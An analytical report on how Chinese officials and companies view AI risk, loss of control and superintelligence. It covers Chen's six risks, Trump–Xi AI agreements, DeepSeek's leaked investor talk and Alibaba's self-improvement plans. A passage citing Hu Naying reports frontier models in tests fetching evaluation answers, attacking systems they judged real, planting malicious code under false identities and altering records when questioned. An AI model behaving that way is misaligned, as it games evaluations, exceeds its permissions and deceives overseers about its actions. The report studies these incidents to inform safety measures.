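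*中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site JRJ, gives Chen's list at length. The first risk is political. Chen wrote that "hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk, threatening China's political system and ideology. As an example, Kyle Chan told Infobae that a fake recording might convince people Xi had made an announcement he never made.

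Chen's second risk is hacking. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that finding software flaws was becoming an industrial process. The third is espionage and leaks, including Chinese users typing sensitive information into foreign AI products. Chen also pointed to open-source agents such as one nicknamed "Lobster", which became hugely popular in early 2026 and could let outsiders take over a person's device.

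The fourth risk is American dominance, though Chen wrote only of "relevant countries". He accused them of using trade blacklists, technical controls and closed-source products to hold others back. The fifth is harm to society and public administration from problems such as biased algorithms, poisoned data and confusion over who is responsible for an automated decision. The sixth is war, for which Chen cited the American and Israeli conflict with Iran, where he thought AI had gone from a supporting role to a key one.

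None of these six risks is AI escaping control, copying itself or improving itself. Chen comes closest when he describes cyberattack and defence as fully automatic, with "AI against AI", but the threat he has in mind is the countries and organisations that would use such tools.

This partly reflects his job. In April Chen had published a more general article on threats to China in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal. It listed six categories of threat, including foreign-backed subversion, espionage and the great powers' contest over technology, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). The September list applies many of the same worries to AI. It is therefore good evidence of what the Ministry of State Security watches for, but weak evidence of whether other parts of the government worry about runaway systems.

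Chen's remedies begin with party control and place no new legal duty on companies. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reports in *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* that he wanted party control of the internet and data, closer work between agencies, a platform for supervising AI safety, early warning of risks, better laws and more technological innovation. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls security "the baseline requirement" but also asks for "a systemic leap" in China's AI capabilities, so he probably doesn't think the technology is advancing too fast.

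Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, went further in an interview with Infobae. He thought Beijing was approaching the coming talks with Washington as a matter of rivalry and would never trade political security or control of data for an international safety agreement. Chen's fourth risk supports Gao's point about rivalry. Gao's claim about what Beijing would never trade is a prediction, and Chen's remedies include deeper international cooperation.

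### Official texts on AI escaping control

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains the most direct official wording on loss of control. Experts drew it up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The first version, from September 2024, did not rule out AI one day obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, kept the warning and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

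These passages concern escape and copying, which are different from RSI. A program could copy itself without any copy being better than the original. The framework is guidance that gives regulators and the writers of technical standards a common list of risks, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

Xi has used similar language. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on his July speech in Shanghai, quotes him as saying that measures against loss of control (失控, shikong) must improve in good time. The agency's reporters add that China wants to stop AI from getting out of control and turning against human well-being. But they give biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data as their examples of what could go wrong if people ignored the risks. Like "human control", shikong can cover a badly regulated industry as well as a system that resists its operators.

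The same commentary lists rules that do bind companies. China has amended its Cybersecurity Law to cover AI, and regulators have issued special rules on deepfakes and generative AI. The commentary does not connect any of these rules to AI that copies or improves itself.

In October, Hu Naying gave a more technical account in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) of recent cases in which frontier models exceeded their instructions during tests. Hu helps run the safety governance department at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body. Some models fetched the answers to an evaluation from outside. Others concluded that a target was probably a real system, but then reasoned that it was part of the test and continued. One created false identities to push malicious code into a real open-source project and altered its activity records when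 people questioned it.

CAICT ran its own tests to reproduce this behaviour. Hu reports that, under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. Hu thinks a gap has opened between what models can do and the controls that keep them within bounds, but says the incidents don't prove that AI is generally out of control or conscious. Hu adds that in some of the tests, the developers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users would have.

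Judging by the article's subtitle, about letting safety "keep up with technological progress", Hu wants to close that gap by speeding up safety work. Hu recommends network isolation instead of a written instruction not to go online, human approval for actions that involve money or industrial equipment, and independent tests of highly autonomous models before release. Such tests could delay a product, but Hu doesn't propose slowing research. These are one specialist's recommendations, and no company has to adopt them.

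Hu also concedes that China's methods for testing models for dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring them after release are incomplete. These gaps would matter in any negotiation over a slowdown, because each government would need a reliable way to tell when a model had crossed an agreed limit.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 to discuss AI among other subjects, and little about each meeting is public. The first meeting was in Beijing in May. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from a centre at Tsinghua University, says that the two leaders agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. People's Daily Online (2026) gave the same account in June, and complained that American institutions, companies and politicians had since smeared China's AI industry.

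After the September summit, the American government announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Here "super intelligence" means AI in general. The leaders had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, so the channel was the newer idea. If an AI agent being tested at an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a working channel would let them ask.

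The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and the two governments described the result differently. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

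| Point | Meeting | Who made it public | What is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | May | Chinese state media and CISS | Written Chinese accounts |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | September | American government | American announcement |
| Some "joint guardrails" | November | Trump | Remarks without details |
| AI "always under human control" | November | Chinese government | Chinese account of the talks |
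| People involved in military decisions made with AI | November | Bessent | Remarks only |

The Chinese phrase from Shenzhen was not a concession won in the talks, because Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai four months earlier. Bessent's version is more specific, but it comes from only one side. It is also a looser requirement than it may appear, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Chen wrote in his September article that whichever side used algorithms for more precise judgement and strikes would hold the initiative in battle, which is a reason to doubt that Beijing would readily accept tight limits.

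None of the points in the table restricts how fast either country may develop AI. They don't mention AGI or self-improvement either.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, China's preferred setting for international AI policy. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the signatories and describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony.

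The organisation is part of a longer diplomatic effort. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, told reporters that month that China was carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and a later action plan, and had built the World AI Conference into a platform for cooperation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Xi told the conference that AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance. He also objected to governments stretching the idea of national security, a complaint Chinese officials often make about American chip controls.

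This addresses a different problem from the executives' proposal. Amodei and the others worried about how quickly a few companies were making their models more capable. Chinese diplomats talk more about which countries get to use AI and help write its rules. Developing countries that lack chips, data and trained staff have good reason to care about that, whether or not they believe AGI is close.

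Hürriyet's report of the signing does not mention AGI. The conference also produced action plans on cooperation and ethics, and a chair's statement. The passages Xinhua quotes from the statement concern graded management of risks and faster work on standards. These accounts do not present the organisation as a response to AGI, though they don't show whether the founding agreement itself mentions it.

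A broad membership would help the organisation with standards and training but give it little power over the pace of frontier research. Only a few countries have companies that build the most capable models, and a slowdown would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments above all.

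## The start-ups that name AGI as their goal

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, has named AGI as its goal since it began work in 2023. At a private meeting in May 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that AGI took priority over profit and described the steps he expected to lead to AGI. He gave no date and admitted that nobody had yet found a way to take the next step.

Critics such as Zhu Song-chun think companies talk about AGI mainly to raise money. Liang was raising money when he gave this talk, but he had stated the same goal in years when he was turning down outside investment. DeepSeek is therefore a better test of this criticism than rivals such as Z.ai (also called Zhipu), MiniMax and Moonshot AI.

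### A private talk, edited and leaked

Liang seldom speaks in public, and this talk was not meant for the public. It took place online on 20 May and lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes, including about an hour of questions at the end. A transcript spread on Chinese social media two months later. DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*.

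There is still good reason to believe the leak. For *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温 (2026) of China's National Business Daily checked their copy with an institutional investor in DeepSeek, who told them that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were credible. The main message had also reached the press long before the leak. On 22 May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang was telling investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation.

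The exact words are less reliable. The technology site Huxiu (2026), in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）*, warns that names and figures may be wrong because software transcribed the recording and AI tidied up the result, without separating the speakers. News outlets then published shortened versions. 李 and 温 cut about 34,000 characters to 7,300. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* is an English selection of the questions and answers, despite its title.

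In one garbled exchange, an investor asks about a coding agent catching up with the "MILES/office level", and Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain while the "MIS" one is only a goal. The Low Down's editors take "MILES" and "MIS" to mean DeepSeek's own training software. Since the question was about catching up, the speakers more probably meant Opus and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic. If so, Liang was fairly confident of matching Opus and much less sure about Mythos, the stronger model.

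### The ladder

Liang described AI progress as a ladder on which each rung depends on the one below. The first rung was language models. The rung for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The rung for 2026 is agents, which use chain of thought to plan and carry out long tasks. After that he expects continual learning, then models that develop their own successors, and finally embodied AI that can do housework and look after old people.

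He did not formally define AGI. He came closest when he described the rung after continual learning, where a model "can do everything humans can do", including research on the next model. "Everything" presumably means work that doesn't need a body, since robots come later on his ladder. According to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within the year, but added that this would not be AGI.

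The step that remains unsolved is continual learning. Liang wants a model that keeps learning over a long period as a person does, and he thinks the lack of this ability limits today's agents. A programmer knows a company's code far better after six months of working on it, but an agent doesn't, because its parameters stopped changing when its training ended. Engineers can give the agent notes, but it has to read them again before each task.

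When an investor asked when the breakthrough would come, Liang answered that learning was a problem, not a single technology, and might need many techniques. He told another that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but none worked yet, and that everyone else was in the same position. His ladder therefore gives the order of the steps but no dates. AGI may also need something that isn't on the ladder, or continual learning may matter less than he believes. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes him as believing in an inevitable causal link between automated learning and general intelligence. Liang gave investors reasons for that belief but no experiment that supports it.

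Liang sees continual learning as a means to recursive improvement, because a model that could keep learning would be much more useful to DeepSeek's researchers. One questioner assumed that continual learning was what people abroad call recursive improvement, but a model could keep learning about a company's code without ever building a better model.

Those researchers already use AI in their work. Liang said that the first purpose of each new DeepSeek model was to be useful inside the company, so that the team could build the next version faster, and he called this the fastest route to AGI. He added that AI was still doing this work alongside people rather than by itself, so by his account DeepSeek does not yet have RSI.

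Liang used the word "singularity" (奇点, qidian) for the point at which models build their own successors. He said the change would be long and gradual, although the English word usually suggests a sudden break. When an investor asked whether AGI had any critical point, he answered that it had none but that progress would be "non-linear". If each model cut the time needed to develop the next one by a fifth, for instance, progress would speed up with every version, but AGI would not arrive on a particular day.

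He said he put robots last because building embodied AI by hand is exhausting, whereas a model that can do research could design the robots itself. He also ruled out work on video generation and on world models, which predict how physical surroundings change, because he thinks neither does much to raise the upper limit of intelligence.

ChinaTalk found that nobody mentioned the dangers of AGI during the investor meeting, which lasted nearly four hours. A founder who expects models to design their own successors might have raised them, though one would not expect a long discussion of safety at such a meeting. A senior DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, did voice concern about AI's impact at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, where Liang had sent him in his place. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reported those remarks and Chen's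 statement that AGI had been the company's fundamental goal from the start.

### Compute as the main gap

Liang told investors that every difference between Chinese and American AI, including in talent and model quality, came down to compute. He reasoned that researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so gain less experience.

Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He estimated that the largest American models activate about 800 billion parameters for each piece of text they process, while the largest Chinese ones activate only tens of billions. He said that to train a model as large as the American ones, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting chips for research. Huawei had allotted it about 16,000, or 8 percent of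 the Huawei chips it would need. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train such a model even if it spent all the money it was raising.

For this reason he saw no sign that making models larger had stopped working. People in Silicon Valley might worry about reaching a limit, he said, but Chinese companies had never had enough chips to get near one. He expected to buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price and build large computing clusters, though he hoped to avoid designing chips. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that rivals needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

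In a single passage of the transcript, 凤凰网科技 quotes Liang giving three different estimates of how far behind China was: 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, and two years with a twentieth of the compute. He may have been comparing different things, or the software may have transcribed him wrongly. He wanted to shorten the gap to six months and then to three.

Liang's answers about data also suggest that a shortage of compute doesn't fully explain why DeepSeek was behind. Training an agent takes many worked examples prepared and checked by experts, and he said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were doing this labelling. At first he blamed a shortage of capital. When another investor asked whether the new money would help, he said that the bottleneck was time, because American companies had started earlier and Chinese ones had been working seriously on it for only half a year. If he was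 right, DeepSeek would still have been behind in 2026 even with all the money and chips it wanted, though he expected Chinese companies to have largely dealt with the problem within a year.

A lack of compute was also a convenient explanation to give the investors, because it implied that DeepSeek's researchers were as good as anyone's and that the investors' money would buy them the compute they needed.

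### Why Liang thinks restraint makes AGI likelier

Liang calls DeepSeek's strategy "restraint" (克制, kezhi). It covers releasing models openly, charging less than customers would pay and not chasing every market. He told investors that this was more than generosity, because it made DeepSeek more likely to build AGI.

He argues that if AI came to account for something like 10 percent of the economy, no company could keep it all, because everybody else would find ways to stop it, and that a company that limits its own share in advance will meet less resistance. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence* compares this outlook with Daoist philosophy, describing AI as a tide that no company can own.

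Liang called a stable team DeepSeek's most important interest, perhaps its only one. As long as the team stayed, he said, it would certainly build AGI, and a lack of money or other resources could delay it by a year at most, according to HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司 梁文峰四小時投資人會議講了甚麼？*. He believes researchers stay partly because their work reaches a lot of people. When he cut one model's price by three quarters, employees cheered in the company's group chat. The more efficient designs that keep costs low also let DeepSeek train larger models on the same chips.

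Liang's point about staff is plausible, though stock options probably help too, and he said the funding round had made departures less likely. His point about resistance is weaker, because his main evidence was that DeepSeek had so far succeeded despite a poor starting position, and that single case has several possible explanations. He also told the same investors that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the three most efficient companies in the field. None of them gives away its best models, so openness can hardly be necessary for getting close to AGI.

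Restraint also costs DeepSeek less than it sounds. The company prices its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, so that the income pays for the hardware in ten months. Liang called this a reasonable profit and put it at about six times the cost, which fits a server that lasts five years, or six times ten months. When somebody at the meeting objected that this was too much, he agreed there was room to cut prices.

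An older calculation gives a similar ratio. DeepSeek estimated that a day's traffic in February 2025 would have brought in $562,027 at full price, compared with $87,072 spent on renting the chips. ChinaTalk treats the larger sum as what DeepSeek earned on an average day, but EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes that real revenue was far lower because much of the use was free or discounted. Neither calculation includes salaries or the cost of research.

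Liang said no other company can make money by running DeepSeek's open models at these prices, because rivals' costs are several times higher. Releasing the models openly therefore takes little business away from DeepSeek. But its low prices do reduce its income. Liang told investors that customers would use almost as much at twice the price, which would nearly double DeepSeek's API income.

### What changed after 2024

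In May 2023 Liang told the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next, according to the translation in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). High-Flyer is the hedge fund whose profits paid for DeepSeek. In a much longer interview in July 2024, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said "our destination is AGI". Several of his other positions have changed since then.

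| Subject | July 2024 interview | May 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investment | No plans in the short term | Raising about 50 billion yuan |
| Prices | A small margin above cost | Hardware paid for in ten months |
| Open models | "We will not change to closed source" | The strongest models will probably stay open |
| Main gap with the US | Originality | Compute |
| Products | No need to build applications if others do | A general-purpose agent, starting with coding |

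DeepSeek's most obvious change is in its position on outside investment. In 2024 it was the only one of China's seven leading large-model start-ups that had not raised outside capital, and Liang said money had never been the problem. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* links the reversal to growing pressure from ByteDance and well-funded start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

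His account of the gap with the United States has changed less than the table suggests. In 2024 he already said that DeepSeek's real difficulty was the bans on advanced chips. But he also argued that the deeper problem was a habit of imitation, and he estimated that the best Chinese methods needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. By 2026 he presented efficiency as a Chinese strength. He had some grounds for this, since DeepSeek's models had become famous after 2024 for doing a lot with little hardware.

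### "The eve of AGI"

DeepSeek used grander language in a hiring announcement in late June 2026, a month after the investor meeting. It said it wanted to "at least double the size of every department" and become a "driving force" in creating AGI, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek hiring spree*. The headline of TechRadar's *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI* comes from the same announcement.

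"The eve" suggests that AGI is very close. Liang had told investors that the most important remaining problem had no working solution and that the change would be gradual. The two statements are compatible if "the eve" can mean a period of years, but a job applicant would probably expect AGI sooner than an investor would. Liang's talk to investors is the better guide to what he expects, because recruitment notices are written to attract people.

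The jobs are more practical. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* lists 33 positions in seven categories. One of the teams hiring builds coding agents and measures its work against Anthropic's Claude Code. The turn towards agents had begun by March, when Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reported 17 openings for agent specialists and other staff.

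The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), from an Australian policy institute, concludes from the advertisements that DeepSeek is changing from a research laboratory into a commercially oriented developer. It also reports plans for an agent that can find weaknesses in code, as Anthropic's Mythos does.

That is a fair description of the products, but it doesn't show why DeepSeek is building them. Agents are the current step on Liang's path to AGI, and a coding agent is the product most likely to speed up DeepSeek's own research. DeepSeek would be hiring people to build one whether it wanted only AGI or only customers. Job advertisements for staff to run a large sales force or a consumer app would be better evidence that it had changed course.

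### Is it fundraising language?

There are reasons to be suspicious of the talk and its leak. Liang was speaking to people who were deciding whether to buy shares. The round eventually raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to a Chinese report translated by Sinocism (2026). The leak was also well timed. On 15 July, a week before the transcript spread, Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had begun a second round at a valuation 37 percent higher and was preparing to list its shares, possibly in 2027. HK01 reported that some people in China suspected investors of spreading the transcript to drum up interest, but it offered no proof.

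But Liang had been talking about AGI for three years, and for most of that time he was not seeking outside investment. He stated the goal in 2023, when his own hedge fund was financing the company, so it cannot have begun as a pitch to investors. A wish to attract them might still explain why he spoke about it at such length in 2026.

Liang put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the round, about 40 percent of the total and twice as much as Tencent, the next largest investor. This is strong evidence that he has confidence in DeepSeek but weaker evidence of sacrifice, because he got shares in return. If the second round closes at the reported valuation, those shares will be worth about 27 billion yuan on paper.

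The income that DeepSeek passed up is more telling. When its chatbot suddenly became famous in early 2025, Liang chose not to spend heavily on keeping the new users or making money from them. At one point the company didn't even want to keep the service running. He told investors that consumer products were sesame seeds and that there were watermelons further on. A shortage of chips may have made that choice easier, since each extra user took up computing power that researchers wanted. Even so, most start-ups with a worldwide hit would have tried to profit from it, and DeepSeek had no investors to impress at the time.

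Liang did not ask his new shareholders to bet on AGI alone. He said that DeepSeek could earn several hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and that about $1 billion a year would cover its costs. If technical progress stopped altogether, selling access to its models would be enough to support a listed company. "At bottom we are a company", he told them, adding that the government wouldn't give him a single cent. (The state's AI investment fund did join the round, with 1 billion yuan, but it was buying shares like everyone else.)

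This evidence makes it unlikely that AGI is only a slogan at DeepSeek. It also shows that Liang has not yet had to give up much for this goal, because the research he wants to do has produced models that people will pay for. Keeping to it will be harder if shareholders want a product that takes DeepSeek away from his planned steps to AGI. He told investors that he wouldn't make video generators even though they were good business, but a listed company may find that kind of promise difficult to keep.

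### Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot

DeepSeek's rivals MiniMax and Z.ai rely on different markets. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that MiniMax earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue outside China, compared with 9.8 percent for Z.ai. MiniMax therefore has to compete directly with American products. Z.ai depends much more on Chinese buyers, so the government's push for AI adoption at home matters more to its sales.

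MiniMax and Z.ai also talk about AI that improves itself, MiniMax in connection with its M2.7 model and Z.ai in its plans for models that train themselves. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also includes a feedback loop with the physical world, which Liang would leave until last.

Liang told investors that Z.ai released its models because it felt forced to, whereas DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start. In 2024 he had complained that Z.ai responded to DeepSeek's price cuts by making only an entry-level product cheaper. Liang is a competitor, and he was asking the investors for money, so his remarks aren't good evidence of what Z.ai's founders want. Even if Z.ai released its models reluctantly, it could still be sincere about AGI.

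Moonshot looks more like DeepSeek. Epoch AI found that both companies' job advertisements concentrate on improving language models or building products with them, while the large platform companies spread their research more widely. A start-up with limited money would have to focus like this whatever its goal was. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, is more willing than Liang to appear in public. He and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, gave keynote speeches at the industry event covered in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

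None of this shows how Tang, Yang or MiniMax's founders define AGI or when they expect it, and revenue shares and job advertisements don't show what they would give up to reach it. The charge that companies talk about AGI to raise money is therefore harder to dismiss for these three than for DeepSeek.

These start-ups have a strong incentive to keep investors interested. Liang thinks that far too many Chinese companies are building large models and that three or four will remain, perhaps two big and two small. If he is right, some of the start-ups that now talk about AGI will run out of money before it is clear whether they were serious about building it.

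## The large technology companies, from a superintelligence road map to open doubt

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company behind the Qwen models, says it is working toward superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out that aim in September 2025 and repeated it a year later. The founder of its cloud business, however, dislikes the term "AGI". Other large Chinese technology companies have been more guarded. Tencent's chief AI scientist wants a long-term AGI organisation in China but has called this a personal goal. ByteDance leaves the subject mainly to its research group, and Huawei's founder has described AGI as something Americans pursue.

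These companies earned their money from shopping, games, advertising or telecoms equipment long before they built large models. They don't depend on AGI the way DeepSeek does, but several of them benefit when customers buy more computing power.

### Wu's three stages

Wu spoke on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. In the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he defines AGI as a system with general cognitive abilities like a person's, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that surpasses human cognition and can keep improving itself. He also describes self-improvement as the way to reach ASI.

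Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable". ChinaTalk republished a column on the speech by the writer Afra, who also translates the phrase as "a certainty". Wu gave no date for AGI or ASI. His evidence was that in about three years models had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of a PhD, and had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That shows rapid progress on problems whose answers people can check, but it doesn't make success at every other kind of work certain.

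In the first stage of Wu's road map, the "emergence of intelligence", models learned from the text that people had put on the internet. He placed 2025 in the second stage, "autonomous action", in which people set the goal and AI breaks it into steps and uses tools to carry them out. He considered better coding a necessary step toward AGI, because an agent that can write software isn't limited to the tools it started with. AI would surpass people in the third stage, "self-iteration".

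It is unclear where AGI belongs in this scheme. In September, Wu described it as still to come. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reports that six weeks later, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he named the stages as emergence, AGI and ASI. He reportedly said that the industry was entering the second stage and that AGI was already a reality. If the report is accurate, Wu was either counting the agents of 2025 as AGI or using the term in its looser sense of general-purpose AI. Either way, calling AGI inevitable would be a much weaker prediction, because customers could already buy it.

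### Why Wu thinks human data is not enough

Wu argued that AI could not surpass people by studying only what people had written. He said it had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people had created those subjects and expressed them in text, so models could learn from the original material. In most other fields, he said, models learn from second-hand summaries.

Wu gave the example of a car company's chief executive who plans next year's product from customer surveys and internal meetings. An AI system that had only the surveys would be limited by them, but one with all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car. Drivers might say in a survey that they want a longer range, while the cars' records show that few of them ever drive that far. Wu compared this with self-driving software, which improved when engineers stopped writing rules and let it learn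 directly from sensor data.

He expected models with access to such data to start teaching themselves. They would build their own training infrastructure, improve their data supply and upgrade their architecture. Every interaction would adjust their parameters, and after countless cycles an early form of ASI would emerge. Wu called this point a "singularity", after which technological progress would speed up beyond anything people can imagine.

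This account conflates continual learning with recursive self-improvement, which Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek treats as separate steps. A model that learned from every warehouse delivery might become very good at deliveries without learning how to design a better model.

Wu's argument about data is more convincing for cars than for self-improvement. Building a better model mostly takes code, mathematics and experiments on computers, and Wu himself says AI already has the original material in those fields. A laboratory might therefore achieve RSI before its models had learned much from roads or factories. Even for cars, complete records would show how people use the features they have, but not whether they would pay for one that nobody has built.

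### How the road map sells Alibaba's products

Wu spent much of the rest of the speech on Alibaba's business. He predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems and that a "super AI cloud" would be the next computer. He said the world might have only five or six such clouds, and described Alibaba Cloud as one of very few companies that could combine its own chips, data centres and models. He wanted Qwen, whose models Alibaba mostly gave away, to become the "Android" of the AI era.

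Every stage of the road map would increase demand for what Alibaba sells. Agents that work day and night need servers, and Wu imagined that each person might one day use 100 graphics chips. A carmaker that followed his advice about raw data would need somewhere to store and process it. The figures with dates were also about infrastructure. Alibaba would invest 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years, and its data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

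Afra thinks Wu believes what he said, and calls the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. Company leaders had kept quiet about grand visions since 2020, when Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma criticised China's regulators and the huge share listing of Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, was cancelled. In its introduction to the column, ChinaTalk agrees that Wu seemed sincere, but thinks Alibaba's share price, which rose on the company's cloud growth and spending plans, is probably a bigger reason for the speech.

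An executive may believe in ASI and also know that investors like to hear about it. Still, Wu's speech is weaker evidence of conviction than DeepSeek's record, because he did not describe anything that Alibaba would give up. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) notes that he was already making sweeping claims in 2024, saying that generative AI would take over the digital world and transform the physical one.

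Wu asked how people would live alongside ASI. He answered that Alibaba was optimistic and that ASI would magnify human intellect as electricity had magnified physical strength. He did not explain how people would control a system that rewrites itself.

### What changed at the 2026 conference

Alibaba was still aiming for ASI at the next Apsara Conference, but Wu talked more about the quantity of machine thinking. The conference opened on 22 September 2026, ten days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development. Wu said the technical path to ASI was gradually becoming clear, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026). He had said almost the same thing in 2025.

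The new theme was an "era of machine intelligence". Wu estimated that machines did less than 3 percent as much thinking as people and would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) also reports his forecast that machines would handle 99.9 percent of cognitive work. That is the same prediction, because machines that did 1,000 times as much thinking as people would do 99.9 percent of the total.

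This would be hard to measure, and more thinking isn't the same as superintelligence. A billion chatbots could produce far more text than humanity without any of them being a better engineer than a good human engineer. But the amount of machine thinking is close to what Alibaba charges for. Cloud companies bill customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and Wu compared tokens to electricity and chips to generators. *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), in Beijing Business Today, contrasted his 2025 prediction of self-improving superintelligence with his new description of intelligence as a commodity.

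Wu was also more modest about existing products. He compared AI coding tools to the first electric lights, which mainly replaced lamps and candles, and said that the defining products of the new era had not appeared yet. In 联合早报's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026), he said that machine intelligence is not a substitute for human intelligence. He argued that painting survived the camera, which freed painters from having to produce a likeness.

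Alibaba's language on self-improvement became stronger. In 2025 Wu had treated it as a future stage. A year later the company named recursive self-improvement (RSI) as its specific path to superintelligence, according to 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*. In Alibaba's version, a model finds its weaknesses from real feedback, designs experiments, prepares training data and judges the results. Raw data from the physical world, which Wu had stressed in 2025, has no special role in this loop. Alibaba (2026) said that its Qwen3.8-Max model had completed 33 cycles of this kind in a month of automated runs. IT之家's *阿里 Qwen4 和下代视频模型训练中，Qwen4.5 后模型将扩展至 5-10T 参数* (2026) reports more cautiously that RSI had "preliminarily" entered model training, inference and chip design.

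Alibaba's plans had grown too. It intended to build models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, up from 2.4 trillion in its flagship, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). Wu wanted Alibaba Cloud's data centres to exceed 20 gigawatts by 2032, though he said supply shortages were limiting how fast it could expand.

Beijing Business Today reports that Alibaba's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was about 67.7 billion yuan, well above the 48.4 billion yuan in revenue from its AI cloud and computing services. In August the company raised about $10.2 billion by selling new shares in Hong Kong, according to 聯合新聞網's *阿里推最強AI晶片槓輝達 真武V900明年Q1量產* (2026). Its shares rose 5.1 percent on the day Wu spoke.

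Alibaba needs so much money that it has a strong reason to describe an almost unlimited market. Its spending is better evidence than a speech, because it will lose a great deal if demand for AI falls short. But the same data centres can serve ordinary customers, so the spending shows confidence in AI generally, not necessarily in ASI.

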